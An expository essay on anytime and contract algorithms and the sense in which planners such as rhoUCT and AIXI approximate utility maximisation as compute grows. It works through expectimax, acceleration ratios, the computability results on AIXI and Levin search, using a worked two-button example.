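# Anytime algorithms and utility maximisation in the limit of increasing compute

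## What is an anytime algorithm, and why call one a utility maximiser?

An anytime algorithm returns an answer whenever a user interrupts it, and the answer should be better the longer the algorithm has run. A chess program, for example, plays some legal move if it has ten seconds and usually a stronger one if it has ten minutes. Artificial intelligence researchers developed the idea in the late 1980s while building planners and medical decision systems for situations where a perfect answer would come too late to use.

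Some anytime algorithms choose actions for an agent, and a few of these provably approach the best possible choice as computing time grows without bound. "Best" is defined by a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. Because of such proofs, people often call the agent a utility maximiser, or an approximation to one. But that label is based on how the algorithm would behave with unlimited time, which no agent has, so it may not fit a program that must act after a second or an hour.

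### Histories, policies and expectimax

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent interacting with its surroundings in cycles. (AIXI is an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly.) In each cycle, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a function that takes a history and returns the next action. An environment specifies how likely each observation and reward is to follow any given history and next action. This definition can represent either the true environment or the agent's model of it, which the agent usually has to learn and which may be wrong.

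The value of a policy is the total reward that an agent following it can expect over the next *m* cycles, where *m* is the planning horizon. An agent might pursue something other than total reward, so we write *U* for any utility function on histories and treat total reward as a special case.

Exact planning in this setting goes by the name of expectimax. It alternates between maximising over the agent's own actions and averaging over what the agent may observe next. For a horizon of two cycles, with current history *h*, model ρ, actions *a* and percepts *x* (a percept is an observation together with its reward), the formula is

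$$V(h)=\max_{a_1}\sum_{x_1}\rho(x_1\mid h a_1)\,\max_{a_2}\sum_{x_2}\rho(x_2\mid h a_1 x_1 a_2)\;U(h a_1 x_1 a_2 x_2).$$

Longer horizons repeat the pattern. The agent takes whichever first action attains the outer maximum.

For example, an agent has a machine with two buttons and presses twice. If it presses left first, it earns 5 points, and either button then gives 2 more. If it presses right first, it earns nothing, but a lamp lights up green or red with equal probability. When the lamp is green, left gives 20 points and right gives 0; when it is red, left gives 0 and right gives 6. Expectimax works backwards from the second press. The best second press earns 20 points under green and 6 under red, so pressing right first has an expected total of ½ × 20 + ½ × 6 = 13 points, compared with 5 + 2 = 7 for pressing left first. The agent should therefore press right first, although a planner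 that looked only one step ahead would press left for the 5 points.

An agent that completes this calculation is a utility maximiser in the plainest sense, because no other action has a higher expected utility under its own model and up to its horizon. But the calculation takes a lot of computation. Veness and colleagues give the work for plain expectimax as the number of action-percept pairs raised to the power *m*. With two actions, four percepts and a horizon of *m* = 20 cycles, this is 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸ branches.

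### Anytime algorithms, contract algorithms and the factor of four

In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz complained that computer science judged algorithms almost entirely by the time they need to finish, as if an unfinished computation were worthless. His example was a patient in intensive care with fast-changing respiratory symptoms. A program can keep refining the probability of a condition, but the patient is short of breath while it runs, and a rough estimate now may be worth more than a precise one later. Horvitz wanted methods whose results lose value gradually as the available time shrinks, a property he called graceful degradation.

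Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term "anytime algorithms" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. They imagined a robot beside a conveyor belt that must classify each object after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt. The robot has time to spare when one object arrives alone, but less time per object when several arrive together. An algorithm suits this job if the robot can suspend and resume it with negligible overhead, if it gives some answer whenever it is stopped, and if its answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. Dean and Boddy distinguished anytime algorithms from traditional ones by the last two properties.

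Comparing such algorithms requires a performance profile for each, which gives the expected quality of its answer as a function of its running time. Dean and Boddy sketched several shapes. An ordinary algorithm has a one-shot profile, in which the answer has no value until the algorithm finishes and doesn't improve afterwards. Many iterative methods have diminishing returns, improving quickly at first and slowly later. When the robot has several objects to think about and returns diminish, it should spend its next slice of thinking time on the object whose profile is rising fastest. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveys the control problems that arise when a system contains several anytime algorithms. Dean and Boddy assumed that utility never falls with further deliberation, which simplifies the analysis but isn't guaranteed by the definition of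 a planner.

A contract algorithm needs its running time as an input and may have no useful answer if someone stops it earlier. One example is a search that sets its lookahead depth from the time available and has no result until it completes that depth. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) observe in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain because they can use simpler data structures. However, they are less flexible, since one cannot always know beforehand when the answer will be needed.

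Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, showed how to build an interruptible algorithm from a contract algorithm. Their method runs the contract algorithm for 1 second, then restarts it for 2 seconds, then 4, 8, 16 and so on. When interrupted, it returns the result of the longest finished run. These runs end at seconds 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. The worst time to interrupt is just before a run ends. Just before 31 seconds, for example, the longest finished run is 8 seconds, and 31/8 is a little under 4. In general, once the run of length 2ᵏ has finished, the next finishes at time 2ᵏ⁺² − 1, so the elapsed time never reaches four times the length of the longest finished run. This worst-case factor is called the acceleration ratio. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) interprets it as a hardware speedup, meaning that on a processor four times as fast, the interruptible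 system does as well as a single contract run that had the right deadline from the start.

Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that four is also the best possible ratio on one processor when nothing is known about the deadline. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules attain it. The optimal ratio falls with more processors. For *m* processors, Bernstein and colleagues derive a ratio of (m+1)^((m+1)/m)/m, which is about 2.6 for two processors and approaches 1 as *m* grows.

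Information about the deadline helps too, though less reliably. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* that an exact prediction of the interruption time lowers the ratio at that time to 2, while the worst case stays at 4. An arbitrarily small error in the prediction can push the ratio back almost to 4. If the prediction is a probability distribution, some doubling schedule achieves a ratio of at most about 2.77, where the ratio is the expected interruption time divided by the expected length of the longest finished run.

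The factor of four applies to time, and the resulting loss in quality depends on the performance profile. If quality rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of time, the loss is at most the quality gained from two doublings. If a contract algorithm yields nothing in under ten minutes, running it for 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 minutes produces no result until minute 31. In the limit of unlimited time the loss disappears, because a quarter of an unbounded budget is still unbounded. Statements about the limit therefore hold for both a contract algorithm and its interruptible version, even if the two behave differently at minute 20.

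### A planner with a utility slot

ρUCT, the planner in Veness and colleagues' agent, is already interruptible, so it needs no schedule of contracts. It runs simulations that start from the current history and alternate between choosing an action and drawing a percept from the model ρ until they reach the horizon. In the part of the future it has already explored, the planner favours actions with high average returns but occasionally tries the others. Beyond that part, it chooses actions at random by default. After each simulation, it updates the average return of every step along the path. When time runs out, it selects whichever first action has the highest average return.

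Suppose the planner has run one simulation of each button on the two-button machine. Left always scores 7. Right depends on the lamp and on a random second press, so it scores 20 a quarter of the time, 6 a quarter of the time and 0 half the time. The planner therefore recommends left, the worse action, three times in four. With more simulations it learns which second press scores best under each colour, the average for right climbs past 7 towards 13, and the planner recommends right. Veness and colleagues carry over a theorem from earlier work on this type of search: with a suitable exploration constant, the probability that the planner picks a suboptimal action goes to zero as simulations accumulate. How the planner acts beyond the explored region makes no difference in that limit, but they note that it matters a good deal when time is short, as the example suggests.

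This program defines what counts as good in one place, the number it adds up along each simulated path. That place is a utility slot, the part of an algorithm where a programmer supplies a utility or reward function and can replace it without changing the rest. In the expectimax formula, the slot is the *U* at the far right. In ρUCT, the programmer can keep the same model and compute a different number from the simulated history. The only other change needed is to the assumed range of rewards, because the rule that balances exploration against exploitation divides by it.

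Exchanging the utility function can change behaviour in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose the programmer reverses the sign of every payoff on the two-button machine. Pressing left first now loses 7 points. Pressing right first loses nothing, as long as the agent then presses the button with no payoff, which is left under red and right under green. The planner with reversed payoffs therefore converges on the same first press as before but the opposite second press, so an observer who saw only the first press could not tell the two utility functions apart.

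An algorithm can converge on the best action by some utility function without having a utility slot. Dean and Boddy's robot has procedures that return better reactions the longer they run, but the utility that grades those reactions is part of the analysis of the problem, and the procedures need not contain it. Similarly, an image classifier that sorts objects into bins ever more accurately may approach the best sorting policy without any code that specifies the value of a correct bin. In that case there is no utility function to replace, so an engineer who wanted to optimise for something else would have to build or train a different classifier.

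### The argument from the family

Running a planner with 1, 2, 3 and more simulations gives an algorithm family, which is a sequence of agent programs indexed by budget. The budget is the amount of computation, measured in time, steps or simulations, that the agent may use before it must act. A contract algorithm takes its running time as an input, so it gives a family with one member for each running time it can accept. People usually justify calling a finite planner a utility maximiser with the following argument about its family.

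1. The program that runs belongs to a family whose members share the same code and differ only in their budget.
2. As the budget grows without bound, the family converges on the action that maximises expected *U*.
3. A program in such a family takes its description from what the family converges on.
4. So the program is rightly described as maximising *U*, imperfectly.

People who argue this way tend to leave the third step unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Theorems like those Veness and colleagues cite support the second step but not the third, which is a claim about how to describe programs and needs a separate argument.

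The argument still has some force, because it explains the direction in which a planner's choices change as its budget grows, and why replacing the function in the slot redirects them. Horvitz's paper contains an earlier version of the idea. He wanted reasoning under limited resources to have a property he called endpoint convergence: as the share of the required computation that a system receives approaches one, the value of its answer should approach the optimum, so that the system reverts to ordinary rationality once it has all the resources it needs. (This value excludes losses from delay.) Horvitz's endpoint is the finite amount of computation that solves the problem completely. ρUCT's averages come from random samples, so they are only guaranteed to settle on the exact values in the limit, and for AIXI no finite amount of computation is enough. The argument therefore replaces Horvitz's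 condition of complete resources with a limit that no machine ever reaches.

### Three different limits

"In the limit" is also ambiguous, because at least three quantities can go to infinity: the computation spent on each decision, the agent's experience of its environment, and the size of the class of models it considers. Veness and colleagues' paper contains a result about each, and it is easy to cite a result about one as if it applied to another.

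The theorem about ρUCT describes what happens as the number of simulations per decision grows while the history, horizon and model stay fixed. Veness and colleagues state it for the true environment, μ, but a planner converges on the best action in the world only if its model is μ. The agent they built plans with a learned model, so more simulations bring it closer to the best action according to that model. Suppose a planner for the two-button machine has a model in which the lamp is always red. It values a first press on the right at 6 and a first press on the left at 7. With unlimited computation, it settles on left, which is the wrong button.

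A separate theorem covers learning from experience. The agent holds a mixture, a set of candidate models whose weights it updates by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. If the true environment is in the set with initial weight *w*, the expected squared errors of the mixture's predictions sum to at most −ln *w* over the agent's whole life. For a thousand equally weighted candidates, the bound is about 6.9. Because the bound holds however many predictions the agent makes, the errors must approach zero. The theorem covers only predictions, and only those about what follows the actions the agent actually takes.

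The third quantity is the size of the model class. A larger class is more likely to contain the truth, or something close to it. AIXI is the extreme case, with a class that includes every computable environment. But a larger class also raises the bound on total error, which is about 13.8 for a million equally weighted candidates, and a straightforward update of the mixture takes time proportional to the number of candidates.

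The two-button machine shows how far apart these limits can be. Suppose the machine resets after every second press, and the agent plans only to the end of each round. It considers two models, the true one with a fair lamp and a false one in which the lamp is always red, and it gives the true model a weight of 1/10. The agent then values a first press on the right at 6 + 7 × 1/10 = 6.7 and one on the left at 7, so it presses left. Both models agree about what the left button does, so the agent learns nothing about the lamp and presses left again in every later round. It earns 7 points a round forever when it could have earned 13, even though its predictions are perfect, its model class contains the true model, and its planning can be exact.

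If the agent planned further ahead, it would try the right button. Over three rounds, it would value that trial at 21.3 points, against 21 for staying with the left, because a single green lamp would settle which model is true. The planning horizon is therefore a fourth quantity that a claim about "the limit" has to specify.

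## Can any algorithm approach the ideal agent AIXI?

AIXI plans by expectimax, like the agent with the two-button machine, but its model is a mixture of every environment that a computer program can simulate. Two papers give different answers about whether an algorithm can approach AIXI because they consider different versions of it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, wrote that some algorithm produces a sequence of actions that eventually converges to AIXI's exact action, although nobody can be sure when it has done so. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, concluded that AIXI "cannot be approximated using finite computation".

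### AIXI's formula

In cycle *k*, with a horizon that ends at cycle *m*, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

"Arg max" means the action that attains the maximum. The alternating maxima and sums are ordinary expectimax, with the total reward from *r_k* to *r_m* as the utility.

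The last sum is AIXI's model. Each program *q* is a candidate environment, which reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. The condition under the sum keeps only the programs that respond to the actions *a*₁ to *a_m* with exactly the percepts *x*₁ to *x_m*. These sequences begin with the agent's actual history, so the sum excludes any program inconsistent with it. Each remaining program is weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Hutter justifies this preference for short programs by Occam's razor. Program lengths depend on the programming language (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine), so each language has its own version of AIXI.

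Suppose only two programs fit the history of the two-button machine. A 3-bit program predicts that the lamp will be red, and a 5-bit program predicts that it will be green. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% of the total. Pressing right first is then worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.8 points, against 7 for left, so AIXI presses right. If the green program needed 8 bits, right would be worth only about 6.4 points and AIXI would press left.

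No computer can finish the sum over all programs. Some programs run forever without printing their next percept, and no general procedure can identify them, because that would solve the halting problem. A computer can still run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight once that program has printed the required percepts. The running total never falls, and it approaches the true sum from below.

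Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine defines it. Suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. Then another program could simulate it and act as an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. Because this environment is computable, it has some positive weight *w* in AIXI's mixture. AIXI receives only zero rewards there and learns to predict them, so its expected value eventually falls below *w*. But deviating would have an expected value of at least *w*, so AIXI would be choosing the worse action, which contradicts its definition.

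### What "approach" means

A function *f* is limit computable if there is a computable function φ, which takes an input *x* and a number of steps *k*, such that

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\varphi(x,k)=f(x).$$

Leike and Hutter equate limit computability with having an anytime algorithm, because the algorithm has an answer ready at every step, and that answer will be close to the correct one if it has run for long enough. Even approximating a function that is not limit computable requires an oracle for the halting problem, a hypothetical device that no ordinary computer can replace. Leike and Hutter therefore require any model of a perfect agent to be limit computable, since a model that no program can approach would be useless as a guide to practical research.

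This guarantee is weak, as the halting problem shows. An algorithm can guess whether a program halts by answering "no", running the program, and changing the answer to "yes" if the program stops. The guess is eventually right for every program and changes at most once, but after a billion steps of "no", the user can't tell whether the answer is final. The definition is also weaker than Dean and Boddy's, because it allows the guesses to get worse for any finite stretch before they converge.

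### Which versions of AIXI are limit computable?

Leike and Hutter place several versions of AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are from being computable. Their results for AIXI need only these levels:

- Δ₁ problems are computable.
- Σ₁ problems ask whether some number *k* passes a test that a computer can carry out. Whether a program halts is one of them.
- Δ₂ problems are limit computable.
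- Π₂ problems ask whether for every *i* there is some *k* that passes a test, for example whether every program in an infinite list halts. Some of them are not limit computable.
- Δ₃ problems would be limit computable for a machine with a halting oracle, and Δ₄ problems need a stronger oracle still.

A version of AIXI is "hard" for a level of the arithmetical hierarchy if we could use an algorithm for it to answer every question at that level. Σ₁-hardness rules out a computable agent but allows a limit-computable one, while Π₂-hardness rules out both.

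The versions differ in three ways. First, the agent may have a discounted infinite horizon, where it multiplies the reward in cycle *k* by a discount γ_k and the discounts have a finite sum, or a finite lifetime, where it counts all rewards equally up to cycle *m* and ignores later ones. (Leike and Hutter treat *m* as an input to the algorithm. For one fixed *m*, the best policy up to that cycle is a finite lookup table, which is computable even if nobody knows which table is right.) Second, the value function can be iterative or recursive, which matters when an environment may stop producing percepts. Third, the agent may be exactly optimal or ε-optimal, meaning that after every history its expected value is less than ε below the best attainable.

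| Value function | Horizon | Exactly optimal AIXI | ε-optimal AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Discounted, infinite | Δ₄, Π₂-hard | Δ₃, Π₂-hard |
| Iterative | Finite lifetime | Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| Recursive | Discounted, infinite | Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| Recursive | Finite lifetime | Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |

In each cell, the first entry is an upper bound on the difficulty and the second is a lower bound. The lower bounds rule out limit computability only for the iterative version with an infinite horizon, where they rule it out for the ε-optimal agent too. Leike and Hutter proved this for a universal machine they built for the proof, so AIXI might be easier to compute with a different machine.

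For the iterative version with a finite lifetime and both recursive versions, the bounds on exactly optimal AIXI are Σ₁-hard and Δ₃. Limit computability (Δ₂) lies between them, so these results don't settle whether any of the three is limit computable. Their ε-optimal counterparts are limit computable, but the lower bound shows that they are not computable for some universal machines.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), the later journal version, appeared in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2018. It uses the recursive value function throughout, which Leike and Hutter call "arguably the correct one", and this lets them treat finite lifetimes and discounting together. AIXI now has one main entry, with the same bounds as the recursive rows above. The iterative version with an infinite horizon has a separate table, and its bounds for AIXI are also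 unchanged, although Leike and Hutter repaired a proof about the iterative value function. They also swapped the symbols *V* and *W* for the two value functions, which can confuse anyone comparing the papers. The abstract still contains the claim that AIXI is not limit computable, but the theorems don't establish this for the recursive definition that the paper now uses.

### When two actions tie

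One obstacle to computing AIXI's action is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Suppose pressing left always earns 1 point. Pressing right picks a program at random from an infinite list, choosing program 1 with probability ½, program 2 with probability ¼, program 3 with probability ⅛, and so on, and earns 1 point if that program halts. If every program halts, pressing right is also worth exactly 1 point. A computer that runs the programs might estimate the value of pressing right at 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. These estimates converge to 1 but never reach it.

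Leike and Hutter use an environment of this kind and break ties in favour of the action whose payoff depends on the programs. The agent must then press right exactly when every program in the list halts, which is a Π₂ question. An algorithm that compares estimates will press left at every finite budget, even when the rule requires right. The proof concerns an agent that plans in this one environment. It is unknown whether AIXI's own mixture often produces such ties, and Leike and Hutter list a question of this kind, about the iterative version, as an open problem.

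This obstacle is less serious than it sounds, because tied actions are equally good. In the example, an agent that always presses left is optimal and trivial to program. More generally, suppose an agent has finitely many actions and its estimate of each action's value converges to the true value. If it always picks the action with the highest current estimate, it will eventually pick only optimal actions, although it may switch between tied ones forever and so never converge on a single choice.

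Requiring only ε-optimality lets the choice of action converge too. Leike and Hutter round the estimated values to a grid with spacing ε/2 and break ties in a fixed order. The choice also converges if the agent keeps its current action until another action's estimate is higher by a fixed margin. Once the estimates have nearly settled, each further switch must raise the value by at least some fixed amount, so the agent can switch only finitely many times. If the margin also shrinks fast enough from one cycle to the next, the agent's total future loss is less than ε.

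### When the environment may end

The other obstacle comes from programs that get stuck. A program might print three percepts and then loop forever, so that no fourth percept ever arrives. Leike and Hutter informally describe such an environment as having ended. Let *P*(*x*₁…*x_k*) be the probability that the environment produces the percepts *x*₁ to *x_k* in response to the agent's actions. Up to a constant factor, the two value functions at the start of the agent's life are

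$$V_{\text{iterative}}=\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{x_1\ldots x_m}P(x_1\ldots x_m)\,(\gamma_1r_1+\cdots+\gamma_mr_m),$$

$$V_{\text{recursive}}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{x_1\ldots x_k}P(x_1\ldots x_k)\,\gamma_kr_k.$$

The iterative function multiplies even the first reward by the probability that the environment lasts until cycle *m*, and then takes the limit as *m* goes to infinity. A reward therefore counts only if the environment continues forever. The recursive function weights each reward by the probability that the environment lasts long enough to produce it.

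For example, one button gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a reward of 0.01, and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the iterative function, the first button has a value of 0, because no sequence of two or more percepts can follow it. The agent therefore presses the second button and gets a hundredth of the reward it could have had. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent using the iterative function in such an environment does not maximise expected reward.

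The iterative function is also harder to compute. As *m* increases, its value can rise when new rewards arrive and fall when a program turns out to have stopped. Computing it requires a limit over running time for each *m*, then a second limit over *m*. The recursive function avoids the second limit if rewards are never negative, because looking further ahead then never lowers the total. An algorithm can therefore extend the horizon and the running time together and approach the value from below.

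Leike and Hutter's hardness proof depends on this difference. Suppose the action left gives a reward of ½ in every cycle forever. The action right gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, but each reward comes only after the next program in an infinite list halts, and the environment ends if one never does. With the iterative function, right has value 1 if every program halts and 0 otherwise. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine whose mixture assigns a weight of ½ to an environment like this and only ⅛ to the ordinary mixture. The correct action is then better than the other by at least ⅛, so even an agent allowed to fall short of the optimal value by up to 1/9 has to answer a Π₂ question.

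With the recursive function and discounts of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, one program that never halts hardly matters if it is far down the list. If it is program 1,000, the agent still receives the first 999 rewards, and the missing ones make up only 2⁻⁹⁹⁹ of the total.

The requirement that rewards are never negative limits which utility functions a programmer can use. Leike and Hutter consider knowledge-seeking agents, which maximise what they expect to learn instead of reward. These agents have limit-computable ε-optimal versions when the horizon is finite. When the horizon is infinite and discounted, their value can fall as the agent looks further ahead, and the proof shows only that the ε-optimal versions are in Δ₃. So changing the utility function alone can remove the guarantee that some anytime algorithm approaches the agent.

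### The limit-computable agent

Leike and Hutter combine the recursive value function with ε-optimality to get an infinite-horizon agent that comes within ε of AIXI's expected reward. An anytime algorithm converges on this agent's actions. The tolerance ε can also shrink towards zero at any computable rate over the agent's life, so that the loss relative to AIXI vanishes.

This loss is measured with AIXI's own mixture, so the agent inherits AIXI's mistakes, including its tendency to explore too little. To get closer to the best action in the true environment, Leike and Hutter adapt Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp. BayesExp explores for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and otherwise acts like AIXI for one cycle. The threshold falls over time, and so does the share of cycles spent exploring. Leike and Hutter replace BayesExp's exact policies with ε-optimal ones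 and prove that the resulting agent is limit computable. In every computable environment, the average gap between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero with probability 1. The theorem requires a discount under which the agent's planning horizon grows slowly enough with age. Geometric discounting, in which each reward counts a fixed fraction less than the one before, meets this condition.

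### How Hutter's two claims fit together

Hutter's 2003 claim is about the formula with a finite horizon *m*. For a fixed *m*, a computer can approximate the value of every action in the limit. The formula still ignores rewards from programs that stop before cycle *m*, but this adds no second limit when *m* is fixed. If one action is strictly best, an algorithm that follows its highest estimate will eventually choose that action and stay with it, as Hutter wrote. If several actions tie, his claim needs qualifying, because the algorithm will eventually choose only among the best actions but may never settle on the one that a fixed tie-breaking rule selects.

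The 2015 claim that AIXI cannot be approximated depends on the iterative value function, an infinite horizon and a specially built universal machine, so it doesn't contradict the earlier claim. Under the recursive definition, computation is still useful for approaching AIXI, because an anytime algorithm can get within any fixed ε. The second step in the argument from the family is that the programs converge on the best action. For AIXI, the safest form of that step is this weaker result about getting within ε.

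Neither claim provides a usable bound on how long the algorithm must run. Suppose that left gives a reward of ½ forever, while right gives 1 forever if a particular program halts and leads to an environment that ends if it doesn't. A sensible anytime algorithm recommends left until it sees the program halt, then switches to right. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine that gives environments like this enough weight that the wrong choice loses at least ⅛ in value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For that machine, no computable rule can determine in advance how long the algorithm must run before its choice is within 1/9 of the best, because such a rule would solve the halting problem.

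The problem is much easier when the agent knows its environment, and that environment is computable and never ends. If the discounts are also computable, the agent can ignore everything beyond the point where the remaining rewards could change the value by at most ε/2, calculate the rest as accurately as it needs to, and stop with an ε-optimal action. So most of the difficulty in approaching AIXI comes from the programs in its mixture that may or may not produce another percept. Hutter considered the convergence to AIXI too slow for direct practical use and designed a computable agent, AIXItl, that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers.

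## How can running every short program lead to the best action?

If a problem has a fast solution method that nobody knows, some computer program still carries out that method. One way to find it is to run every program, giving short programs more time than long ones, and test whatever they print. Levin used this idea in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check. Hutter adapted it for problems whose answers are hard to check, and for AIXItl, which chooses actions.

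### Levin search

In *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, Levin (1973) studied problems where, given some *x*, one must find a *y* with a property that a fast algorithm can check. In factoring, for example, it takes some work to find two numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 are correct. Most of the two-page paper concerns six problems that are as hard as any of this kind. Levin also stated, without proof, that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an additive term that depends on the length of *x*.

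Computer scientists now call this algorithm Levin search. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes it as running all programs in parallel and giving a program of *l* bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. A 3-bit program gets an eighth of the time, and a 10-bit program about a thousandth. Levin search checks each answer a program prints and stops at the first correct one. The check is essential because most programs print nonsense. The fractions add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 get ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ of the time, which uses all of it.

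On a single processor, the search can run in phases. In phase *i*, it restarts every program shorter than *i* bits and runs each program of *l* bits for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps. In phase 10, for example, each 3-bit program runs for 128 steps and each 9-bit program for 2. The phase takes at most 2ⁱ steps in total, because the programs' fractions 2⁻ˡ add up to at most 1.

Now suppose that a program of *l* bits finds a correct answer, and that running it and checking the answer takes *t* steps. It succeeds by the first phase in which 2ⁱ⁻ˡ is at least *t*, or equivalently 2ⁱ is at least 2ˡ × *t*. Each phase is twice as long as the one before, so this phase takes less than 2 × 2ˡ × *t* steps, and all the phases together take less than 4 × 2ˡ × *t*. The factor of 4 comes from restarting, as it did for contract algorithms. A machine that could suspend and resume programs at no cost would need at most

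$$2^{l}\cdot t$$

steps, which is the bound that Hutter gives.

For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,048,576 × 1,000, or about a billion steps. A processor that performs a billion steps per second would take about a second. A 40-bit program with the same running time raises the bound to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ steps, which would take the same processor nearly 13 days.

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so a short, slow program can give a smaller bound than a long, fast one. A 10-bit program that needs 500,000 steps gives a bound of about 500 million, half the bound for the 20-bit program, even though it runs 500 times as long.

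Levin's "constant factor" is 2ˡ, which depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. Suppose that trying every possible answer takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, while some 20-bit program needs only *n*². Ignoring restarts, Levin search takes about 2²⁰ × *n*² steps. That is 400 times as many steps as trying every answer when *n* is 20, but fewer from *n* = 30 onwards.

For long programs, the factor is impractically large. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asks whether the exponential dependence on program length in Levin's results could be made polynomial. Even so, Hutter mentions successful applications of Levin search to difficult machine learning problems. Schmidhuber extended Levin search to a series of tasks with his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which reuses solutions to earlier tasks when possible.

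### From correct answers to good ones

Levin search needs a checker but no utility function. For example, a programmer who knows how the two-button machine works could ask for any plan with an expected total of at least 7 points. The search might then stop at "press left twice", which qualifies. A threshold of 13 points would make it find the best plan, but a threshold of 14 would make it run forever because no such plan exists. The search therefore guarantees the best plan only if the programmer already knows how much that plan is worth. If it is interrupted before it finds a correct answer, it has nothing to return.

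Solomonoff's *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986) applies the method to optimisation with a time limit. The programmer supplies a program *M* that scores each candidate, and the task is to find the highest-scoring candidate before time runs out. The search can no longer stop at the first acceptable answer, so it keeps the best candidate found so far and returns it at the deadline. This makes it an anytime algorithm with *M* as its utility function.

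If *M* always finishes, the search eventually scores every candidate, so its best score approaches the highest attainable score. But the search no longer has a test for when to stop. Solomonoff notes that in the most general problems of this kind, it is impossible to know whether an answer is the best possible or only the best found so far.

Solomonoff also replaced the fractions 2⁻ˡ with any probabilities that express what the programmer knows about likely solutions. He justified this by imagining a casino where every bet has the same prize but bets differ in price and chance of winning. A gambler who wants to win once at the lowest expected cost should place bets in order of probability divided by price, highest first. In a search, running time takes the place of price, so a solution with probability *p* that takes *t* steps to generate and test turns up within a small multiple of *t*/*p*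 steps. Setting *p* = 2⁻ˡ gives Levin's bound again. If a good heuristic raises the probability of the 20-bit program from a millionth to a thousandth, the search needs about a million steps instead of a billion.

For an agent, the score *M* would be the expected reward of a policy. No computer can calculate this exactly under AIXI's mixture, so *M* can't be used to search for AIXI's policy. Hutter lists reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, among the problems that can't be put in a form suitable for Levin search.

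### Searching for proofs instead of checking answers

Some simpler problems don't suit Levin search either. One is deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical formula true. If the answer is "yes", Levin search can check a combination that works, but there may be no similar evidence to check if the answer is "no". Hutter's 2002 algorithm can handle this and any other problem with a formal specification, such as a slow program that always gives the right answer. It searches for faster programs along with proofs that they always agree with the specification, so it doesn't need to check individual answers.

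Three processes share the processor:

- **Process A** gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs. When a proof establishes that a program *p* always agrees with the specification and never runs longer than a time limit *t_p*, process A adds *p* and *t_p* to a list.
- **Process B** gets 10% of the time and calculates the time limits on the list for the current input *x*. It divides its time among them as Levin search does, and records the program with the lowest limit so far.
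- **Process C** gets 80% of the time and runs the program that B currently recommends, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, restarting each time. When a program finishes, process C prints its answer and the whole algorithm stops.

Hutter proves that the total time on input *x* is at most

$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

for every program *p* that has such a proof. Here time_{t_p}(*x*) is the time it takes to calculate the limit *t_p*(*x*), and *d_p* and *c_p* are constants that don't depend on *x*. The factor of 5 comes from process C. Because it keeps restarting with double the time, it may need up to four times *t_p*(*x*), and it has only 80% of the processor, so the total is 4/0.8 = 5.

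The exponential factors are now in the other terms. The constant *d_p* is 40 × 2 to the power of the combined length of the program and its time limit. This matters little for large inputs if the time limit is much quicker to calculate than the answer. The constant *c_p* comes from the proof search. For a proof of *L* bits, it is 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹ multiplied by a term that grows like *L*². If that term is exactly *L*², a 100-bit proof takes about 10³⁶ steps, and a realistic proof would be much longer.

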